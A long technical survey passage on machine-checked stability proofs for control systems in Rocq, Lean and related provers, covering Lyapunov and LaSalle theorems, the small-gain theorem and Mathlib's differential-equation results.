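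Rouhling built on Coquelicot, which extends the standard library without new axioms and adds a general theory of limits. CoRN was unsuitable because the proof of LaSalle's principle argues by contradiction. Coquelicot had few results about vectors and matrices, so Rouhling took these from the Mathematical Components library. Each library had its own definitions of groups, rings and normed spaces, and connecting them was tedious.

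Rouhling and several colleagues therefore began MathComp-Analysis, which rebuilds much of Coquelicot on the structures of Mathematical Components. In the slides *Formal Proofs for Control and Robotics* (2018), Rouhling reports redoing the LaSalle and pendulum proofs in the new library. The tactics that had proved algebraic identities automatically no longer recognized the new library's real numbers. A replacement for identities with fractions did not finish in reasonable time, so Rouhling had to clear the denominators by hand.

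The new library also lacked a theory of integration, which the usual proof of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires. Affeldt and Stone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Overview of the Lebesgue Differentiation Theorem in Coq*, supplied a central part of that theory, the fundamental theorem of calculus for the Lebesgue integral. *Formalizing concentration inequalities in Rocq* (2025) describes later work on probability that added to the library Lebesgue spaces and a procedure that uses interval arithmetic to check simple facts about numbers.

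### Solutions that exist, and a robot that knows which way is up

In September 2026, nine years after the LaSalle proof, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, proved the missing theorems on top of MathComp-Analysis. They rewrite the equation y′ = φ(t, y) with y(a) = u as

y(t) = u + ∫ₐᵗ φ(s, y(s)) ds.

The right-hand side turns any candidate y into a new function. On a short enough interval, this operation brings any two candidates closer together, so it leaves exactly one function unchanged, and that function is the solution. The library defines functions on the whole real line, so two candidates can agree on the interval but differ outside it. The distance between them is then zero even though they are not equal. Affeldt and colleagues therefore group functions that agree on the interval and treat each group as a single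 object.

Another theorem extends the solution to all later times if φ is locally Lipschitz and every solution from the given start stays in a compact set. A third shows that two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(k(t−a)) apart at time t, if both stay in a region where φ has Lipschitz constant k. Together these results prove what Cohen and Rouhling had assumed.

They do not complete the pendulum proof automatically. The theorem about all later times requires the Lipschitz condition near every point of the space. Rouhling's five-variable equation does not satisfy this condition outside K, where the denominator of the force can be zero, so one would first have to redefine the force there.

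Affeldt and colleagues applied their theorems to an estimator of a humanoid robot's tilt. An accelerometer measures gravity and the robot's acceleration together, so it can't reliably find the vertical while the robot walks. The estimator therefore also uses the robot's velocity. *Lyapunov-Stable Orientation Estimator for Humanoid Robots* (Benallegue et al., 2020) showed how to obtain this velocity from the joint sensors and the robot's contacts with its surroundings.

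The estimator works in two stages, with errors z₁ and z₂, both three-dimensional vectors. Its Lyapunov function is V = |z₁|²/(2α) + |z₂|²/(2γ), where α and γ are positive constants. If p is the length of z₁ and q the length of the horizontal part of z₂, then

V′ ≤ −(p² − pq + q²) = −(p − ½q)² − ¾q².

V′ can therefore be zero only if z₁ = 0 and z₂ is vertical. Because the estimated direction always has length 1, the estimate must then be either correct or exactly upside down. By LaSalle's principle, these two states are the only possible limit points. The limit set of a trajectory in a compact set is connected, so it cannot consist of both points, and every trajectory converges to one of them.

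Affeldt and colleagues also proved that the correct estimate is Lyapunov stable. They have not yet proved that the estimator converges to it from almost every starting point, which is part of the original theorem and matters a great deal for a robot that has to keep its balance. The development has 9,997 lines, not counting the adapted LaSalle proof. More than half are about differential equations and integrals, and any later stability proof in Rocq can reuse that material.

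### From equations to running programs

The pendulum theorem assumes that the controller computes an exact real number at every instant. In practice, a processor samples its sensors at intervals, the sensors have errors, and floating-point arithmetic rounds. Rouhling suggests treating sampling like a numerical approximation of the differential equation and bounding the rounding errors with existing Rocq tools, but does not do either.

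ROSCoq, a framework that Anand and Knepper presented in 2015, lets users describe a robot's physics with differential equations, write the control program in Rocq and prove properties of the resulting system. It uses CoRN's constructive real numbers, so the program in the proof can run. This choice also means that the proofs cannot use Coquelicot or MathComp-Analysis directly.

VeriDrone, a Rocq framework for software-controlled machines, expresses claims in temporal logic, which describes how properties change over time. In 2016, Chan and colleagues used VeriDrone and a Lyapunov function to prove the stability of a PID controller, a common type that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. According to Rouhling, they had no general stability theorem and argued directly about that one system. Affeldt and colleagues report that related 2016 work by Ricketts,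 Malecha and Lerner includes a temporal-logic equivalent of Lyapunov's theorem.

VeriDrone accepts answers from SMT solvers without checking them, so the solvers are part of its trusted base. Rouhling's pendulum proof needs no such solver, but it depends on the unproved assumption about solutions. Newer Rocq tools offer an alternative to trusting a solver for the arithmetic. *Numerical Computations and Proofs* describes an automatic tactic that derives rigorous proofs from approximate numerical solutions, and support for the processor's floating-point arithmetic to make such proofs fast.

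## Lean: a control theory library built on Mathlib

In July 2026 Doll and Shames presented a control theory library built on Mathlib, to their knowledge the first formalization of stability theory in Lean. One part covers the stability of states under a flow, and the other covers components that turn input signals into output signals. Rouhling had to choose between several versions of the real numbers before proving anything about a pendulum in Rocq. Lean users rarely face that choice because most of them build on Mathlib.

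### Stability without distances

The definition of Lyapunov stability in the first section uses two numbers, ε and δ, but δ only has to exist, whatever its size. Doll and Shames therefore replace the numbers with neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood of a point x₀ is a set that contains an open set around x₀. Where distances are defined, this means it contains some ball of positive radius around x₀.

The neighbourhoods of x₀ form a filter. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X that contains X itself, contains every set larger than one of its members, and contains the intersection of any two of its members. Now let Φ be a map that takes an index t and a state x to a state Φ(t, x). A filter F is stable along Φ on a set I of indices if

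∀S∈F ∃S′∈F ∀t∈I ∀x∈S′ Φ(t, x) ∈ S

If F consists of the neighbourhoods of x₀ and I of all times t ≥ 0, this is ordinary Lyapunov stability. Suppose the filter is stable and take any ε > 0. The ball of radius ε is a neighbourhood of x₀, so there is a neighbourhood S′ such that all trajectories starting in S′ stay in that ball, and S′ includes a ball of some radius δ. Conversely, any neighbourhood S includes a ball of some radius ε. The textbook definition gives a δ for this ε, and the ball of radius δ can serve as S′. The library contains a proof of this equivalence, which helps guard against a subtly wrong definition.

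(The definition has one odd case. Bourbaki's definition of a filter excludes the empty set, but Lean's does not. A filter that contains the empty set is stable along every map, since S′ can be empty and then there is no x to check. This can't make an upright pendulum stable, because every neighbourhood of a point contains that point.)

The new definition is more general in two ways. The indices need not be real numbers, so it covers systems that move in steps, such as xₖ₊₁ = axₖ, where Φ(k, x) = aᵏx. F can also consist of the neighbourhoods of a whole set K, such as a periodic orbit. If K is compact and nonempty, stability has its usual meaning, with distance to K replacing distance to x₀. For unbounded sets, the neighbourhood and distance definitions differ. For example, the region |y| < e^(−x²) is a neighbourhood of the line y = 0 in the plane, but it contains no strip of constant width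 around the line because its width tends to zero as |x| grows.

### Lyapunov's theorem for any map

The theorem concerns a map Φ whose indices have an order, with a first index t₀ at which nothing has moved yet, so that Φ(t₀, x) = x for every x. Let K be a set of states and V a real-valued function such that

(i) V is continuous;

(ii) V is never negative, and it is zero exactly on K;

(iii) for each x, V(Φ(t, x)) never increases as t increases;

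(iv) for some δ₀ > 0, the set of states with V ≤ δ₀ is compact.

Then the filter of neighbourhoods of K is stable along Φ for all t ≥ t₀. The state space must also be first-countable, as every metric space is.

Most of the proof is about V alone. Let S(c) be the set of states with V ≤ c. The main step is to show that every neighbourhood U of K includes S(c) for some c > 0. Suppose that some U does not. Then for every n there is a state aₙ outside U with V(aₙ) ≤ 1/(n + 1). From some n on, these states lie in the compact set S(δ₀), so a subsequence converges to a state p. By continuity V(p) = 0, so p is in K. Since U is a neighbourhood of K, it contains all states close enough to p, including later members of the subsequence. This is a contradiction, because every aₙ lies outside U.

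The proof first uses the motion here. By (iii), V(Φ(t, x)) ≤ V(Φ(t₀, x)) = V(x), so a trajectory that starts in S(c) never leaves it. S(c) is also a neighbourhood of K because it includes the open set V < c, so it can serve as the S′ that stability requires for U.

Tan and Platzer's derivation in dL needed the minimum of V on a sphere and the fact that a trajectory can't get past the sphere without touching it. The Lean proof uses neither a sphere nor the continuity of Φ. Doll and Shames also found this proof easier to formalize because it avoids estimates with norms.

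The theorem is false without hypothesis (iv). Tan and Platzer's counterexample to the remark in Khalil's textbook, y′ = y and t′ = 1 with V = y²e^(−2t), satisfies the other three hypotheses for the line y = 0. It fails (iv) because the region V ≤ δ₀ always includes that whole infinite line and so is never compact.

The generality also helps with an ordinary pendulum, θ″ = −a sin θ. Its energy, ½ω² + a(1 − cos θ), violates (ii) if θ ranges over all real numbers, because it is zero at every multiple of 2π. But the theorem allows any first-countable space, so θ can be a point on a circle. The energy is then zero only at the hanging rest state, and the regions of low energy are compact. A proof can therefore keep sin θ, which the dL proofs replaced with θ.

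The documentation page *Lyapunov functions* also gives a local version, in which V has to decrease only inside a compact set s that includes the region V ≤ δ₀. This version also assumes that no trajectory starting in s ever leaves it. For a continuous flow, one can often take s to be a region V ≤ c and prove this assumption from the decrease of V. A trajectory that jumps could leave s in a single step and land where V is larger, so here the user has to supply the assumption separately. In both versions, V may depend only on the state, not on time.

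### Whether this covers hybrid systems

The proof does not use continuity, so Doll and Shames conclude that it applies to hybrid systems. This is right for a deterministic system that runs forever. For example, suppose x′ = −x, a controller also halves x once a second, and a clock runs from 0 to 1 and then resets. If V = x² and K is the set of states with x = 0 and any clock value, the four hypotheses hold and K is stable.

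Hybrid programs are harder to represent with the map Φ, which must return exactly one state for every index and starting state. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains that a program's meaning in dL is a set of pairs of states, so one starting state can lead to many states or to none.

The theorem can still cover such programs through a construction that Doll and Shames do not describe. The indices need an order but do not have to be times. Let each index be a rule g that maps every state x either to itself or to a state that the program can reach from x, and let Φ(g, x) = g(x). A first index t₀ comes before all the rules and leaves every state unchanged, and the rules have no order among themselves. Hypothesis (iii) then means that V(y) ≤ V(x) whenever y is reachable from x. The conclusion means that every run starting close enough to K ends as close to K as required.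 The box in Tan and Platzer's stability formula for switched systems expresses the same condition. The rules leave states without any run in place, so these states cause no difficulty.

So the claim is more defensible than the type of Φ suggests, but the theorem then contributes little to a hybrid proof. The hard part is showing that V does not increase over any run, through every choice, loop and differential equation, and dL has rules for this. Doll and Shames can derive (iii) from the Lie derivative for a single differential equation, but they describe no way to derive it for a program.

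Convergence, however, can fail if the map is discontinuous. For example, suppose the state is a number from 0 to 2, and each step takes x to (x + 1)/2 if x > 1 and to 0 otherwise. With V = x, all four hypotheses hold for K = {0}, and V falls strictly at every step except at 0. But starting from 2, the state moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, converging to 1 instead of 0. If the map were continuous, strict decrease would force the state toward 0. A convergence theorem for hybrid systems therefore needs further assumptions. So does LaSalle's principle, because its proof relies on continuous dependence on the starting state.

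### Hybrid systems elsewhere in Lean

A more direct approach is to formalize hybrid systems themselves, as Milehins and Marghitu (2026) did in *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* for two bodies that collide repeatedly along a line. They used the framework of Goebel and colleagues, which describes a hybrid system by a set of states where it may flow, a set where it may jump, and a map for each kind of change. Their version adds external forces as inputs and a map that gives the system's output.

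Solutions in this framework have two indices, the time t and the number j of jumps so far. If the bodies touch at time 1 and separate at time 1.01, the solution is defined on [0, 1] with j = 0, on [1, 1.01] with j = 1, and from 1.01 on with j = 2. The index j distinguishes the two states at time 1, one before the jump and one after it. Jumps in the model affect only the thin contact layer between the bodies, not the bodies' velocities. The layer changes mode at each jump, and the model discards its remaining dent when the bodies part.

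Milehins and Marghitu proved that, under conditions on the contact law and the forces, the system has complete solutions, which never get stuck. They also proved that solutions branch where contact begins or ends, so one state has several possible futures. A single-valued Φ excludes such branching unless one uses a device like the one above. They found no Lean formalization of the framework to build on, so they wrote a small library. The AI coding agent Claude Code did most of the formalization under human guidance.

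Other work in Lean addresses dL itself. Qian and Platzer cite *dLean*, by Enes and Prebet, on uniform substitution, the central operation in KeYmaera X's kernel. Uniform substitution works on formulas as data, so dLean is a deep embedding. Milehins and Marghitu also cite a dL formalization by Prebet and two more projects from 2026, CORALean by Althoff and SHSLib by Vargas-García.

To be useful to engineers, a Lean embedding of dL would probably need to match Plaidypvs, the embedding of dL in PVS that Muñoz, Balachandran and Dutle (2023) helped build. Plaidypvs contains proofs that dL's rules are sound, and users can apply those rules to their own hybrid programs without leaving PVS.

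### Signals, gains and the small-gain theorem

The library's second part models a component without states, as an input-output map G from an input signal u to an output signal G(u), where a signal is a function of time. An Lᵖ norm measures the size of a signal. For p = 2, it is the square root of the integral of |u|². A nonzero constant signal has infinite size over all time, so the theory uses the size up to time t, written ‖u‖ₜ here, and admits every signal u for which ‖u‖ₜ is finite at each t.

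The map G has finite gain if there are numbers γ, β ≥ 0 such that, for every admissible signal u and every time t,

‖G(u)‖ₜ ≤ γ‖u‖ₜ + β

The gain γ limits how much G amplifies its input, and the bias β allows some output even with no input. If a second map H with gain γ′ and bias β′ follows G, applying the inequality twice gives a combined gain of γγ′ and bias of βγ′ + β′. The Lean proof is only a few lines longer than this argument on paper.

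Feedback is less simple because each component's output affects its own later input. Let e₁ and e₂ be signals from outside, such as a command and a disturbance. The signals u₁ and u₂ that enter the two components satisfy

u₁ = e₁ − G₂(u₂), u₂ = e₂ + G₁(u₁)

By the small-gain theorem, the loop has finite gain if γ₁γ₂ < 1. The proof starts with the triangle inequality, which gives, at every time t,

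‖u₁‖ₜ ≤ ‖e₁‖ₜ + γ₂‖u₂‖ₜ + β₂

‖u₂‖ₜ ≤ ‖e₂‖ₜ + γ₁‖u₁‖ₜ + β₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first and collecting the terms with u₁ gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖u₁‖ₜ ≤ ‖e₁‖ₜ + γ₂(‖e₂‖ₜ + β₁) + β₂

and the same steps give a bound on u₂. Collecting the terms involves subtracting γ₁γ₂‖u₁‖ₜ from both sides, which is valid only if that quantity is finite. This is why the proof works with sizes up to time t.

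If the gains are 0.5 and 0.8, there is no bias, and the outside signals have size 1, then 1 − γ₁γ₂ = 0.6. The first signal has size at most (1 + 0.8)/0.6 = 3, and the second at most (1 + 0.5)/0.6 = 2.5. No smaller bounds would hold for all such components, because both are reached when G₁ multiplies its input by 0.5, G₂ multiplies by −0.8 and e₁ = e₂, which gives u₁ = 3e₁ and u₂ = 2.5e₁. If G₂ multiplies by +0.8 instead, the two components counteract each other, and the sizes are only about 0.14 and 1.07. The theorem doesn't take signs into account, so its bounds can be much larger than the actual signals in a well-designed loop.

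Textbooks usually assume that the loop is well-posed, meaning that every choice of e₁ and e₂ leads to exactly one u₁ and u₂. Doll and Shames avoid this assumption by using a relation, the set of all combinations of outside and internal signals that satisfy the two equations, and proving the bound for every combination in it. This simplifies the formal proof considerably. They note that the idea goes back at least to the engineer George Zames in the 1960s.

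A drawback is that the relation may contain nothing for some inputs. Let G₁ multiply its input by 0.5, and let G₂ output zero wherever its input is below 1 and 0.8 times its input elsewhere. The gains are again 0.5 and 0.8. Now let e₂ = 0 and let e₁ be constantly 2.4. At any moment when u₁ < 2, the second component outputs zero, so u₁ would have to be 2.4. When u₁ ≥ 2, the equations give 1.4u₁ = 2.4, so u₁ would be about 1.71. Both cases are contradictory, so no signals satisfy the equations, and the bound is vacuously true. The same problem arises with a hybrid program whose tests exclude every run. An engineer who relies on the theorem must still show that the loop has a solution.

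The formalization also required decisions that a textbook can skip. In Mathlib, the elements of an Lᵖ space are classes of functions that agree almost everywhere. Adding two of them point by point is awkward, and tactics such as ring, which handle ordinary algebra, do not help. Doll and Shames instead use ordinary functions, with a separate condition that each has finite size on bounded sets. They also replace the interval from 0 to t with any bounded measurable set.

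### What else the library contains

For signals, the library defines causality (the output never depends on later input) and passivity, the subject of the next theorems. For states, it has invariant sets, limit sets, LaSalle's principle, and versions of Lyapunov's theorem for differential equations. The *Basics* chapter of the library's documentation, Nonlinear dynamical systems & control theory, adds solution maps for equations that change with time, where the starting time matters as well as the duration. These maps don't have to be continuous either.

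The worked examples are small. The *Stability* chapter devotes a section to the equation x′ = −rx, whose origin is stable if r ≥ 0 and asymptotically stable if r > 0. In a Hamiltonian system, a state of lowest energy, such as a frictionless pendulum at rest, is stable because the energy stays constant. For signals, multiplication by a bounded function has finite gain. None of these examples contains a controller. One obstacle to larger examples is that Mathlib has no general theorem guaranteeing that solutions of a differential equation exist for all time.

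The documentation is part of the library, and Lean checks the documentation's code examples whenever the library changes. If somebody renames a theorem, an example that still uses the old name causes an error instead of misleading a reader.

### Other control proofs in Lean

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) lists two more collections of control-theoretic proofs from 2026: LeanForControl by Gokhale and Bullo, and control-theory-in-lean by Forgione. The article introduces Lean to engineers who build models from measured data. One of its exercises proves that if |a| ≤ 1, the system xₖ₊₁ = axₖ never leaves an interval [−r, r] in which it starts. The proof uses one chain of inequalities and an induction on k.

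A lemma in Lennart Ljung's standard textbook on the subject gives conditions under which an inverse filter recovers random noise e from the disturbance v that a filter produces from it. Ljung's proof rearranges an infinite double sum. Lean requires a justification for that step, and when Mejari and colleagues looked for one, they found that the step can fail. If v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1) and e(t) = 2^(−t) for all past and future t, then v is always zero, so no filter could recover e from it. This sequence does not behave like random noise, and the lemma does hold with probability one. They proved this corrected version in Lean with the help of Claude Code and checked whether the formal statements matched the original results.

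### The case for one library

Doll and Shames compare their approach with three alternatives. They object to KeYmaera X's special logic and outside solvers, but KeYmaera X is more automated. It proved most of the small hybrid designs in the 2026 competition without hints, while a Lean user has to find a proof for each inequality. This is easy for the damped oscillator in the first section, since the tactic `ring` can confirm that V′ = −V and check both identities with squares. It would be a serious burden for the six-variable system, which required substantial manual arithmetic from Tan and Platzer even with quantifier elimination.

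They complain that Isabelle's analysis is spread over a main library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of separately developed entries. This is a matter of convenience, and it matters less than the fact that Isabelle's libraries already contain a theory of flows, Poincaré maps and a verified numerical solver. Huerta y Munive and colleagues also make much the same argument for Isabelle, that tools built on a general prover benefit as its community adds mathematics, and they cite the growth of both Mathlib and Isabelle's archive. This is a good reason to prefer a general prover to a specialised one, but not to prefer Lean to Isabelle.

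The best-founded objection to Rocq is that its analysis is divided between competing libraries, as Rouhling's work on the pendulum showed. Still, Rocq has finished case studies of the pendulum controller and the tilt estimator, and Lean's control library has nothing of that size. Doll and Shames also describe earlier work as developments of single theorems. That description already slightly understated the work in Isabelle, and it became less accurate two months later, when Affeldt and colleagues published general existence theorems for differential equations in Rocq.

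Another attraction of Lean is that it is a programming language as well as a prover. Kent (2021) announced in *lean4-balance-car* that a Lean program was keeping a two-wheeled robot upright. According to Galois' *Real-time Robotics Control in the Lean Language*, the control step ran every 5 milliseconds. But the project had no model of the robot's physics and proved nothing about the controller, and the stability theorems are still separate from it. Doll and Shames hope that CSLib, a young Lean library for computer science, will lead to verified embedded controllers.

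The new Lean projects also weaken the argument for a single library. They share Mathlib's real numbers and derivatives, which is an advantage over Rocq. But Milehins and Marghitu wrote their own definition of a hybrid system, and Mejari and colleagues defined their own trajectories. With an AI agent, writing a small private library takes little effort and is often quicker than adapting a general one. A result proved with one project's definitions can be used in another only after someone proves that the definitions agree.

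## What Mathlib supplies for a stability proof and what it lacks

In July 2024, Hoang asked the Lean community in *Formalization of Lyapunov's second method for stability* whether Mathlib contained Lyapunov's method. The reply was that it almost certainly did not, because the library had little on differential equations. Two years later, Mathlib still lacked Lyapunov's theorem, which was in Doll and Shames' library, but Mathlib had most of the other parts of a stability proof.

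### Differential equations in the library

The central result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives a solution of x′ = f(t, x) for a limited time. Mathlib's version concerns a closed ball of radius a around a point x₀ and an interval of times around t₀. On that ball, f must be Lipschitz in x, continuous in t and at most L in size. Every starting state within distance r of x₀ then has a solution for all times t with

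L·|t − t₀| ≤ a − r.

A solution that starts in the small ball and moves at speed L or less cannot reach the edge of the large ball before the time interval ends, so it stays where the conditions on f hold. Textbooks often state only the case r = 0. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) explains that the extra radius gives all nearby starting points the same time interval, which a flow requires. The user supplies one set of constants for all of them. If f is continuously differentiable and does not depend on time, the user doesn't have to supply any, because Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem* includes a proof that suitable constants exist.

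In Mathlib, a solution of a differential equation on [0, 1] is a function on all the real numbers, with arbitrary values outside the interval. This keeps the definitions simple, but anyone reading a theorem has to check for which times the equation holds.

Grönwall's inequality limits how fast two solutions can separate. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant K > 0, and two curves start at most δ apart and satisfy the equation up to errors that total at most ε. After time t their distance is at most

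δe^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1).

With δ = ε = 0, this proves that solutions are unique, and with only ε = 0 it proves that they depend continuously on the starting state, which Cohen and Rouhling had to assume in Rocq. The proof uses no integrals or fixed-point theorem, so the uniqueness result applies however a solution was found.

Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* covers solutions on bounded intervals, local flows and uniqueness in ordinary space. For solutions that last for all time, it proves uniqueness but not existence. Yin and Kudryashov formalized existence and uniqueness on manifolds, spaces such as a circle or a sphere that look flat near each point. Their work takes about 2,500 lines and is, to their knowledge, the first such formalization in any proof assistant. In February 2026, part of it was in Mathlib and part was under review.

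Mathlib also has a type called Flow, for continuous maps Φ with Φ(s + t, x) = Φ(s, Φ(t, x)), a theory of omega-limit sets, and the matrix exponential. Many of these results hold in Banach spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions, but that generality is not enough to handle the heated rod. The rod's temperature changes at a rate proportional to the second derivative of its temperature profile. A profile with tiny, dense ripples can have a very large second derivative, so the right-hand side of the rod's equation is not Lipschitz.

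### Two proofs, step by step

The table marks where each step of two stability proofs can be found. "Outside" means Doll and Shames' library.

| Step | Oscillator: x′ = v, v′ = −x − v | Pendulum: θ′ = ω, ω′ = −sin θ − ω |
|---|---|---|
| Solution for a short time | not needed | Mathlib |
| Solution for all time | Mathlib (matrix exponential) | Mathlib (a lemma about manifolds) |
| Uniqueness | Mathlib | Mathlib |
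| V′ and its sign | Mathlib | Mathlib |
| V does not increase along solutions | Mathlib | Mathlib |
| Flow with the angle on a circle | not needed | absent |
| Lyapunov's theorem | not needed | outside |
| Convergence to rest | Mathlib | outside (LaSalle's principle) |

The oscillator is linear, so its equation has the form z′ = Az, where z is the column (x, v) and the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The solution is z(t) = e^(tA) z(0), with

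e^(tA) = I + tA + (tA)²/2 + (tA)³/6 + …

Mathlib contains this series, its convergence and its derivative Ae^(tA). These give a solution for all time without the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, and the proof doesn't need the entries of e^(tA). Grönwall's inequality shows that the solution is unique. The remaining step is the calculation in the first section, which bounds the distance from rest by √3·e^(−t/2). A user can therefore state stability with ε and δ and prove it from Mathlib alone.

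Doll and Shames treat their own example similarly. Their documentation chapter *The exponential contraction flow in 1-d* constructs the flow of x′ = rx directly and then uses V = x², so it needs no general existence theorem.

### Half a unit of time, repeated

The pendulum has no convenient formula, so its proof starts with Picard–Lindelöf. In Mathlib the distance between two points of the plane is the larger of the differences in their coordinates. Take a ball of radius a around a start (θ₀, ω₀). Inside it |ω| is at most |ω₀| + a, so neither component of the right-hand side exceeds L = 1 + |ω₀| + a. With r = 0, the theorem gives a solution for a time

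a/L = a/(1 + |ω₀| + a).

If a = 1 + |ω₀|, this is ½ for every initial state. A larger ball helps little, because the bound on the speed grows with the ball and a single application always covers less than one unit of time, whatever the value of a.

Mathlib's *Uniform time lemma for the global existence of integral curves* extends these short solutions to all time if f is continuously differentiable and there is one ε > 0 such that every point has a solution on (−ε, ε). Suppose a solution lasts until time T. The state at time T − ε/2 also has a solution starting from it, which lasts until T + ε/2. The two solutions agree on their overlap by uniqueness, so joining them gives a solution that lasts ε/2 longer.

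Repeating this in both directions gives, for every a > 0, a solution γ(a, ·) on the interval (−a, a). The formula t ↦ γ(|t| + 1, t) combines these into one solution for all time, since the curve it uses at time t is defined on (−|t| − 1, |t| + 1). For the pendulum, ε = ½ works. Mathlib states the lemma for manifolds, which include the plane, so the user only has to translate between two notions of derivative.

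Mathlib already had the uniform time lemma, which covers the pendulum, when Doll and Shames wrote in July 2026 that it lacked global existence results and so could not yet support a proof, without gaps, that an equation's fixed point is stable. Their claim was therefore too strong. Yin (2026), in *ODE to Joy*, also presents a theorem that gives flows for all time on compact manifolds. But they were right that Mathlib lacked a convenient general theorem, such as one showing that a solution that stays in a compact set lasts forever. Isabelle's *Ordinary Differential Equations* already includes proofs of global existence, and Affeldt and colleagues have published a theorem of this kind in Rocq.

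The lack of such a theorem matters for x′ = −x³. Its origin is asymptotically stable, but its nonzero solutions go to infinity backward in time, as noted in the Rocq section. The solution starting at x₀ does so at t = −1/(2x₀²), so no single ε works for all starting points and the lemma does not apply.

One can avoid this by multiplying the right-hand side by a smooth function that is 1 near the equilibrium, 0 far away and never negative. The new right-hand side is bounded and Lipschitz, so one ε works everywhere and solutions exist for all time. Because the factor is never negative, it cannot turn a decrease of V into an increase. If the stability proof then shows that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay where the factor is 1, those trajectories also solve the original equation. Mathlib has smooth functions of this kind, so a gap-free stability theorem is feasible for any continuously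 differentiable f in finitely many dimensions, though the proof is longer than it should be.

### Assuming the solution

A common shortcut is to assume the flow instead of constructing it. The theorem then takes as a hypothesis a map Φ such that, for every x, the curve t ↦ Φ(t, x) starts at x and solves x′ = f(x) for all time. Such a theorem is valid, but it holds only vacuously if no such Φ exists.

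Peet gives the example x′ = x² in lectures on nonlinear control. Its solution is x₀/(1 − x₀t), which for positive x₀ goes to infinity at time 1/x₀. No map Φ on the whole line therefore satisfies the assumption, so anything can be proved from it. Lean would accept a proof that the origin is unstable, but also a proof that it is stable, even though every solution with positive x₀, however small, moves away from it.

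The usual test for unfinished proofs does not detect this. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a proof with a gap shows an extra one, sorryAx. A finished proof normally shows only Lean's three standard axioms, as Mejari and colleagues explain. The assumption about Φ is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, not an axiom, so it does not appear in the list. The only real protection is to construct Φ for the system in question, as was done above for the pendulum.

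### A pendulum with too many rest states

The pendulum's energy is V = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ, and

V′ = ω sin θ + ω(−sin θ − ω) = −ω²,

so V never increases. As the previous section noted, Lyapunov's theorem still does not apply on the plane, because V is zero at every multiple of 2π. The local version in *Lyapunov functions* is no way out, because it too requires V(x) = 0 exactly when x = x₀, for every x in the space. Taking K to be the set of all the hanging rest states does not help either. For small δ₀, the region V ≤ δ₀ consists of infinitely many separate pieces, one around each multiple of 2π, so it is unbounded and not compact.

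Treating the angle as a point on a circle fixes this, and Mathlib has a type for such angles, Real.Angle, with its own sine and cosine. The region V ≤ δ₀ is then compact, because it is a closed subset of the product of the circle and the interval |ω| ≤ √(2δ₀).

The user still has to move the flow from the plane to the circle. If (θ(t), ω(t)) solves the equation, so does (θ(t) + 2π, ω(t)), because the sine has period 2π. By uniqueness, two solutions that start 2π apart in angle stay 2π apart, so they always represent the same point of the circle and the flow on the circle is well defined.

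The user can also keep the angle on the real line by changing V. Let W equal V for |θ| ≤ π and ½ω² + 2 for |θ| > π. The two formulas agree at |θ| = π, so W is continuous, and it is zero only at the origin. W can increase along trajectories where |θ| > π, but the local theorem requires a decrease only inside a compact set, such as the region W ≤ 1. The user must also prove that no trajectory starting in this region leaves it. A trajectory could leave only by reaching |θ| = π, where V is at least 2, but V starts at 1 or less and never increases.

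This proves stability. Convergence requires LaSalle's principle, because V′ is zero whenever ω = 0. If ω stays zero along a trajectory, then sin θ = 0, so the pendulum is at rest, either hanging or upright. The upright position has V = 2, so on the circle every initial state with V < 2 converges to the hanging position. LaSalle's principle also requires continuous dependence on the initial state, which follows from Grönwall's inequality. The pendulum's right-hand side has Lipschitz constant 2 in Mathlib's distance, so two solutions that start d apart are at most d·e^(2t) apart at time t.

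### Inputs that jump, and inequalities

Mathlib's Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires f to be continuous in time, but a digital controller changes its output in jumps. Let x′ = u(t) with x(0) = 0, where u is 0 up to time 1 and 1 after that. The natural solution stays at 0 until time 1 and then equals t − 1. It has a corner at time 1 and no derivative there, so it does not satisfy the equation at that moment. The mathematician Constantin Carathéodory's weaker notion of a solution requires only that

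x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, x(s)) ds,

which the curve with the corner satisfies.

If the controller makes finitely many changes, one can solve the equation between changes and join the solutions, much as a hybrid program does. The signals in the small-gain theorem are more general and can jump anywhere. Mathlib lacks Carathéodory's existence theorem, which Doll and Shames call crucial for turning a state equation with an input into an input-output map, and which they plan to add. Until then, their argument for a single library is weaker than it sounds, because the parts on states and signals share definitions but no theorem that would carry a system from one to the other.

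Mathlib also has no counterpart to the quantifier elimination behind KeYmaera X. Besides `ring`, it has the tactics `linarith`, for linear inequalities, and `nlinarith`, which multiplies pairs of known facts and then tries linear arithmetic. `nlinarith` can prove that ½(x² + v²) ≤ x² + xv + v², particularly if given the hint (x + v)² ≥ 0. With six variables, the right hint may be hard to find, and when the tactic fails, the user does not learn whether the inequality is false or true but not provable by this method.

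Other gaps are more a matter of convenience. Yin's wish list includes linear and higher-order equations, so for now a user must rewrite the pendulum's θ″ as two first-order equations by hand. It also includes a complete proof that flows depend smoothly on the starting state, and more concrete differential equations. A year earlier, Yin (2025) complained in *existence of local flows* that Lean repeatedly required proofs that functions were integrable and had too few tactics for routine facts about intervals. Formalizing local flows also exposed many errors in the textbook.

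### An exchange of infinite sums

Mathlib is much better equipped for measure theory and probability, and the lemma from Ljung's textbook that Mejari and colleagues examined depends on both. A filter with coefficients h(0), h(1), … turns random noise e into the disturbance

v(t) = h(0)e(t) + h(1)e(t − 1) + h(2)e(t − 2) + …

The inverse filter has coefficients g(0), g(1), …, and the lemma states that applying it to v gives back e. Ljung substitutes the formula for v, which produces a double sum of the terms g(k)h(s)e(t − k − s), and then groups the terms by their total delay k + s. Because the filters are inverse to each other, the coefficients for total delay 0 add up to 1 and those for every other delay add up to 0, so only e(t) remains.

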